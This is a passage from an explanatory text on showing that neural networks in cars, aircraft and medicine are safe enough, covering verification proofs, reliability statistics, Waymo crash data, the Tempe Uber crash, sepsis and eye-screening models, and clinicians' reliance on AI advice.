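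The traffic-sign networks show that a good test score cannot replace such proofs. Two of the three correctly classify more than 95% of German signs, yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36.

Researchers can get closer to a full specification by replacing the camera with an image generator. One competition task does this for an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that control the appearance of the scene, then passes its image to the steering network. A tool can treat the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 properties. These proofs cover ranges of positions and headings, but only for images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover glare on a wet taxiway if the generator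 never produces it.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verification tools use exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round the results of their calculations. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit floating-point format it gives 0, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart and the added 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1, so two processors that add the same terms in a different order can get different results.

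Because of rounding, a network running on an aircraft can slightly exceed a limit that it has been proved never to exceed. Earlier editions of the verification competition VNN-COMP allowed for rounding with a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result can still depend on the software and processor in cases very close to the limit.

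Engineers can use a tool that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors, or prove a stricter limit than they need. If the output must stay below 1.5 and rounding can shift it by at most 0.1, a proof that it stays below 1.4 is enough.

Rounding matters for Safety Nets as well. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, the aircraft's processor might select a different one than the workstation did when it built the lookup table. The list of grid points is finite, so engineers can avoid this problem by repeating the exhaustive check on the aircraft's computer.

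### The value of narrow proofs

Narrow proofs are useful despite these limits, because each one rules out a failure that somebody has named. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Some of the company's properties require the estimate to stay within a stated range for certain readings, and others require it to move consistently in one direction as readings change. The tools proved 45 of the 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 17. Each counterexample gives the developers a specific input to correct, which an average error would not.

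The emergency brake could benefit in the same way if a small network set the braking force from the car's speed and the distance to a pedestrian. Because this network would have only two inputs, a tool could probably prove that it commands full braking whenever the distance is too short for anything less, at every speed the car can reach. Test driving could not establish this for every combination of speed and distance. The manufacturer could then remove the network's failure to command full braking when needed from its list of hazards, provided that the car's computer runs the network as verified. The manufacturer would still have to measure how often the camera network misses the pedestrian or gets the distance wrong, because the proof would not cover those errors.

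## Demonstrating a failure rate by testing and operation

To measure how often the camera network misses a pedestrian, the manufacturer has to count misses in tests or on the road, which takes longer when the permitted miss rate is lower.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the network misses each encounter with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a network with a miss rate of p would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, a pass supports the claim that the true rate is below p at 95% confidence. This requires

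(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

For the brake's target of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, the rule requires 2,995 consecutive encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 100,000 km, that is about 300 million km of ordinary driving. A target of one failure in a billion flight hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

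If the network misses one pedestrian, the manufacturer needs a longer test, because a network whose failure rate is at the limit is more likely to miss at most one pedestrian than to miss none.

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 300 million km |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 474 million km |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 629 million km |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 1,051 million km |

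These figures apply only if the manufacturer fixes the length of the test in advance. If it plans 2,995 encounters and extends the test to 4,740 after seeing one miss, a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%.

Good networks often fail the test too. A network with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 28,000, roughly 28 times lower than the permitted rate.

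### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to flight software in 1993. They considered a ten-hour flight with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹, which is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, testers would expect to run one computer for more than a million years, or 10,000 computers for 114 years, before seeing a failure. Butler and Finelli also rejected extrapolating from the improvement that developers see as they remove faults. They concluded that software may be that reliable, but nobody can show it by testing.

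Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Someone who starts with no strong belief and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it about an even chance of running another 1,000. The chance is 95% only for about the next 53 hours, a nineteenth of the time already observed. Anyone who expects a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

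For cars, the best-known calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse takes

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because the relative error of a count shrinks only with its square root, so the estimate needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

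### Adding other evidence cautiously

A manufacturer usually has some evidence before the road test starts, such as test results for components or for an earlier model. Bayesian inference can include this evidence, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible range of miss rates, and nobody can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the miss rate, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit the statements.

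Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the brake misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000 and is not willing to say more. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable network is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the brake meets its target is then at least

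0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This method reaches 95% confidence after 830 encounters, or 83 million km instead of 300 million. But the assessor was already 90% confident before the test. If the initial confidence is 50%, the method needs 3,270 encounters, slightly more than the zero-failure rule requires.

A single miss can reduce confidence in the claim to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. "At most 1 in 10,000" includes zero, so the least favourable prior now puts the 90% probability on a miss rate of zero. The observed miss rules out that rate, leaving only the 10% assigned to unacceptable rates.

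*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for tests with failures. To get a useful answer, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Evidence of imperfection is easy to supply for a camera network. If the assessor can be 90% confident that the miss rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, one miss during testing raises the number of encounters needed from 830 to about 5,400.

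Salako and Muhammad also calculate how many demands a program must handle before it has a 99% chance of getting the next 46 right. They compare a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with conservative priors that match it only in the total probability given to each of three ranges. The last two columns below differ in where the middle range ends.

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Conservative, range ends at 1 in 10,000 | Conservative, range ends at 1 in 100,000 |
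|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |

Under the uniform prior, the first failure doubles the number of demands required, because the expected failure probability after r failures in n demands is (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The conservative priors require about ten times as many demands when there are no failures. These priors represent far weaker beliefs than the assessor's in the brake example. A uniform prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

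Developers who find a failure may prefer to repair the fault, discard the record and start a new count. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright's 1997 result that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. A repair can also introduce new faults, and repairing a neural network usually means retraining it.

Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the prior strongly influences the answer for ultra-high reliability. An assessor who wants to claim 10⁻⁹ after a feasible test must justify a belief close to 10⁻⁹ before the test, which is the objection Littlewood and Strigini raised.

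### One failure rate or many

All these calculations treat the encounters as independent draws from real use with one fixed miss rate. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue that this assumption is rarely adequate for learned components, because the performance of such components depends so much on context.

In the brake example, only about 30 of the 2,995 random encounters take place on unlit country roads. Thirty encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 9.5% on those roads, a limit almost a hundred times the overall one. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 on unlit country roads alone, the manufacturer would need 2,995 encounters there, which would take about 30 billion km of ordinary driving.

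Herd and colleagues divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain with low wind at night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. Every record carries an explicit measure of uncertainty,

u = W ÷ (n + W),

where n is the number of observations and W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here 2. For the brake, u is about 6% on unlit roads and 0.07% elsewhere. They then weight each situation's result by how often the situation occurs to obtain an overall estimate. When they applied the method to a detector on a public driving dataset, it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate had hidden.

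The method still assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. As with conformal prediction, dividing the data more finely leaves fewer observations in each group.

Independence can also fail because test cars revisit the same places. Suppose the manufacturer collects 3,000 encounters by passing 300 crossings ten times each, and misses at the same crossing have a correlation of 0.3. The encounters are then worth only about

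3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 810

independent ones. *CUBICS* proposes collecting data from components that run in shadow mode, where their outputs do not affect the vehicle. This makes large samples cheaper, but someone still has to establish whether a pedestrian was there when the network detected nobody.

### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory offers another way to move from a test score to a claim about future inputs. A generalisation bound has the form

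true error ≤ measured error + margin,

and holds with a chosen probability. EASA (2024) lists the bounds it asks of developers among its objectives for learning assurance, its development process for learned components. The bounds may support the safety case, and developers must verify them on the test set. In the concept paper that contains the objectives, EASA cautions that they are not yet definitive guidance.

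The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a developer tests a finished network on n independent samples it has never seen, then with probability at least 1 − δ

margin = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n).

A margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires

n = ln 20 ÷ (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.5 million samples.

This is 500 times the 2,995 encounters required by the zero-failure rule. Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for a network that is wrong half the time, whose test score varies most. The score of a network that makes almost no errors varies much less, and an exact calculation accounts for this. A developer with a finished network and a fresh test set should therefore use the exact calculation.

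Choosing between networks makes the margin larger. If the developer tests 100 versions on the same images and selects the best, that version's score may be partly luck. A bound that holds for all 100 at once replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ) and needs 3.8 million samples for the same margin. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control repeated evaluation on a test set because it can invalidate the guarantee.

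Training also selects a network, but from a much larger collection. A network with a million weights of 8 bits each can take 256 to the power of one million different forms. For a bound that holds for every one of these forms, based on a million training images, the same formula gives a margin of about 1.67, or 167 percentage points. Such a bound is uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Researchers have devised tighter bounds that account for how training works or how large the weights are.

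The MLEAP Consortium, working for EASA, tested several of these bounds on small examples and then on aviation tasks. Its *MLEAP Final report* says that the bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are "inconclusive" for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so they tend to rank worse networks higher. The consortium adds that every bound relies on assumptions about the quality of the data. It recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and error analysis.

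Even a precise bound would cover only the average error over the distribution the test data came from, so the system would also need a check for unfamiliar inputs. One of the consortium's targets was 95% accuracy in finding damage on aircraft. In its report, the consortium asks how the errors in the remaining 5% of cases are distributed, which a bound on the average doesn't show.

### Scenario tests and simulation

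The brake's test takes 300 million km mainly because encounters are rare. On a test track, engineers could stage 30 encounters a day with a dummy pedestrian and reach 2,995 in about 100 days. But they choose the scenarios, so the zero-failure rule no longer gives a miss rate for ordinary driving. To calculate that rate, they must multiply the miss rate in each scenario by its share of real encounters, add the results, and allow for encounters that fit none of the scenarios. If only 0.6% of encounters fit none and the brake misses a sixth of them, these misses alone equal the entire miss rate that the target allows.

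A simulator can generate millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage. The manufacturer then has to show that the network does not detect pedestrians in simulation that it would miss with the real camera. To show at 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000, the manufacturer would need to replay 2,995 real encounters in the simulator without one such disagreement. Collecting these from ordinary driving takes the same 300 million km. The simulator saves driving if the manufacturer can reuse it for later networks, but flaws in the simulated images that did not affect the old network may affect a new one.

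Even a perfect simulator wastes most of its runs on easy encounters. Importance sampling generates difficult ones more often and corrects for it afterwards. Each miss counts with the weight

probability of the encounter in real use ÷ probability of the encounter in the test.

Suppose the manufacturer simulates 50,000 encounters on unlit roads and 50,000 on other roads, and the brake misses 500 and 5. Unlit roads account for 1% of real encounters, so each miss there has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated miss rate is

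(500 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.0002,

a fifth of the permitted rate. If unlit roads actually account for 10% of encounters, the same simulation gives about 0.0011, and the brake no longer meets its target. The additional runs make the estimate more precise for the assumed operational profile, but they provide no evidence that the profile is right. If the simulator never generates wheelchair users, they contribute nothing to the estimate at all.

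Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. For example, a network might fail to detect a pedestrian by 40 metres in a tenth of encounters, still fail by 30 metres in a tenth of those, and still fail by 20 metres in a tenth of those. The probability of the whole failure is then 1 in 1,000, and engineers can estimate each factor from a few hundred runs by restarting the simulation from states that reached the previous step. This works well for failures that develop gradually. If the network would not detect a pedestrian at any distance, the first step is as rare as the whole failure, so splitting does not reduce the number of runs needed.

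Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, present a tool that combines sampling with proofs of the kind used in formal verification. In their example, a safety monitor can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of use. A solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe, so the tool samples only the rest, where each run is about 175 times as informative. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in a few input regions, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling to give the same guarantee.

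The tool works on programs with integer inputs, and it requires those inputs to vary independently and have a known distribution. It could suit simple monitoring software better than a camera network. For the brake, darkness, speed and dark clothing do not vary independently, and nobody knows the distribution of camera images.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the largest body of evidence from real operation. Waymo reports that they drove more than 270 million miles (about 436 million km) without a human driver through the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. The table combines Waymo's reported figures with others from its data hub and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The last two columns can be calculated approximately from the others.

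| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,020 | 180 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 | 44 | 8 |

Waymo shows 95% intervals in its charts. A rough calculation from these counts, treating the human benchmark as exact, gives a reduction of 80% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The interval for serious crashes is wider because it depends on only about three events.

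The human benchmark is an estimate. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo uses police data from the areas where its cars drive, adjusts for location and type of road, and leaves out motorways. Waymo also raises the human injury figures because people do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report its own. Clubic gives this correction as 32%. The correction does not explain the result, because without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

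Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison does not match the time of day, and it hardly ever snows in these cities. The taxis often drive empty between trips, so fewer people are in the car to be injured. This could lower the injury count somewhat, but it does not explain the large reduction in injured pedestrians and cyclists.

Waymo calculated these figures itself. A peer-reviewed study covering a smaller distance, 56 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

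The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same places (Carrier Management, 2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which implies about 64 Waymo crashes and a range of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

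The average combines cities with very different results. Crashes were 76% less frequent in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% more frequent in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that result may be due to chance. The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is a stronger reason not to apply the average to a new city.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate in *Driving to Safety*, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen slightly short of the 275 million miles required. There has been at least one death. According to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car does not seem to have caused this crash, but Waymo's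 comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo added 50 million in the last quarter, so it could reach that total in about ten months if nobody else died. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take more than 40 years at that pace. These are rough comparisons, because the American average includes motorways and rural roads. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

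Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may show the value of automatic emergency braking more than that of driving software. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but it does not refute the claim that the taxis injure fewer people per mile than current traffic does.

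Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity and make unusual cases seem less important. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to correct how its cars behaved around construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes of that kind in Phoenix. This supports Koopman's argument, because the company evidently knew of a weakness that the crash statistics did not show.

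David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The crash figures also cover the whole vehicle, including several kinds of sensor and the planning software, so they do not show how often any of its neural networks misses a pedestrian.

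## How people and the surrounding system change the outcome

How a network's output affects a patient or a pedestrian also depends on other software, working routines and people's attention, which can cancel the benefit of a good score or compensate for a poor one.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that can take up to ten weeks. Google's network identified retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

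Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the network. They found that it required better images than the clinics could reliably deliver. Google had designed the system to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. The nurses saw dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed that the eye was healthy. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

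An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme, but only gradable ones. It therefore could not measure the problem that the nurses later had. Suppose that the network finds 90% of the disease in the images it accepts and rejects a fifth of all images, and that half of the rejected patients go to the specialist, who makes no mistakes. If disease is equally common in both groups, the programme finds

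0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

of it. Halving the network's misses would raise this to 86%, but so would halving the rejections, which better lighting might achieve without any change to the network.

During the study, Google's researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records, and fewer people had to travel needlessly (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in the Thai programme. The network therefore worked well in real clinics. But retinal specialists also checked every image as a precaution, and Thailand, with 200 of them, could hardly do this for everyone.

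Poor images also occur outside Thailand. MDedge reports that in a Philadelphia study, photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics, which employed a trained photographer. The way a clinic uses a network can also increase its benefit. According to KFF Health News, a Stanford study found that patients were three times as likely to attend follow-up after a positive result from an AI system. One of the university's eye doctors attributes this to patients hearing the result immediately.

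### A sepsis alarm that learned from doctors' orders

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs and needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which sells records software to American hospitals, built a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of patient data into a probability. It was not a neural network, but its main fault can affect any model that learns from labels.

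According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of those alerts were correct, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Most of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged received antibiotics in time anyway. Doctors were late in treating the other 183, so only about one alert in 38 provided useful information.

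Much of the gap comes from how sepsis was labelled. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, does not call Epic's analysis wrong, because the two groups defined sepsis differently. Epic's score may well have been accurate for its own definition, but a hospital needs warnings about the patients its doctors have overlooked.

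Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it with its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The second version did better than the first at all four. For the comparison below, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

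| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer.

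The comparison also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends ignoring scores that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without an alert. The study was not designed to measure whether alerts improved treatment or survival.

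### The crash in Tempe

The automated Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 detected her well before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigators' final report, reconstructs what the software did as the car approached at about 70 km/h:

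| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
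| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The system first detected the woman when the car was more than 100 metres away, and full braking would have stopped the car in about two seconds. A test that only checked whether the system had detected an object would have counted this as a success. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her movement, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

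Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency because it feared false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. The car was also programmed not to brake hard if doing so could only lessen the impact, not prevent the crash. The software limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, going from zero to the maximum of 7 m/s² would take 1.4 seconds, so even without the suppression, the car could hardly have reached maximum braking in the 1.2 seconds that remained.

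The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a fallback. Uber had disabled it because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The investigators estimate that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. They name her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also blame Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Five months before the crash, the company had begun testing with one operator per car instead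 of two, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the operator-facing cameras.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in emergencies without the earlier delay. It also left Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. None of these changes required a more accurate classifier, although the software might also have predicted the woman's path if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

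### Supervising automation that rarely fails

How well people supervise a system depends on how often it fails, but Uber treated the operator as a safeguard of fixed quality. When a system fails often, people find problems when they check it, so they keep checking. As it improves, they can watch for hours without finding a problem, and their attention drifts. They also get less practice at taking over. When the system does fail, they are slower to notice and worse at handling it.

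This drift in attention is called automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. In this research, people detected failures less reliably when the automation seldom failed, though complacency was lower in simple tasks. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and she spent about a third of her last drive looking down. The NTSB had already found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

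Suppose that a driving system fails 1,000 times over some distance and that drivers catch 95% of the failures. Fifty remain uncaught. An improved version fails only 100 times, but drivers now watch it less and catch 50%, so again

100 × (1 − 0.50) = 50

failures remain uncaught. The system has become ten times more reliable, and the people around it are no safer.

Complacency can cancel only a limited amount of improvement, however. Drivers who let 5% of failures through can at worst let through 20 times as many. If the new version fails less than one-twentieth as often as the old one, fewer failures go uncaught even when nobody is watching. For drivers who originally caught 99.9% of failures, it would have to fail less than one-thousandth as often. The difficult stage is in between, when a system is good enough for people to stop watching but not yet good enough to run unwatched. Driverless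 taxis have no driver to become complacent, so their crash statistics already measure how they perform unwatched by a driver.

A manufacturer could easily overlook the effect in testing. Alert test drivers in their first week with a system may well catch 95% of its failures, but that figure does not apply to a customer who has commuted with it for a year. The manufacturer would have to measure the catch rate again after each major improvement, which takes longer as failures become rarer. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers develop better ways to detect and correct inattention. Cameras that detect when a driver looks away can help, but a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

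### Doctors who check a network's advice

A doctor who reviews a network's suggestion has already seen it, which makes an independent judgement harder. Psychologists call it an error of commission when people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission when they fail to act because no advice came (*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both). For example, a driver might make an error of omission when an emergency braking system gives no warning. Experiments mostly provoke errors of commission, by inserting wrong suggestions.

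In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mainly with nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Specialists who judge images in their own field may be harder to mislead.

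*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-ray images were 13.4 points more accurate when the AI's advice was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those effects held for any AI, advice would improve average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 26% of the time. This is a strong argument for giving the advice, but the students in the experiment became 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease or injury, even though their overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Mistakes on those images are more likely to leave somebody untreated.

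*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
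|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists tended to fail when the apparent AI failed, much like two redundant networks trained on the same data. If they had judged the images independently, and the images were equally hard, they would have done about equally well in both columns. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often both fail. The effect may differ in size in practice, since the suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often. If complacency works in hospitals as it does elsewhere, rarer errors could make readers trust the suggestions even more.

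Warnings about an AI's errors seem to help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who received them were less likely to adopt the AI's bias, although the experiments used fictitious diseases and tissue images. Experience on the job may be a poor substitute for a warning. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The experimenters had not told them whether the AI had been validated, and suspect that most assumed it had.

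### A trial of the whole arrangement

The best evidence from actual care suggests that AI advice does more good than harm in medicine, although these experiments might suggest the opposite. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, software in the AI group assigned each examination to one or two readers. It also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

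The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) define in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The results below come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

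| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

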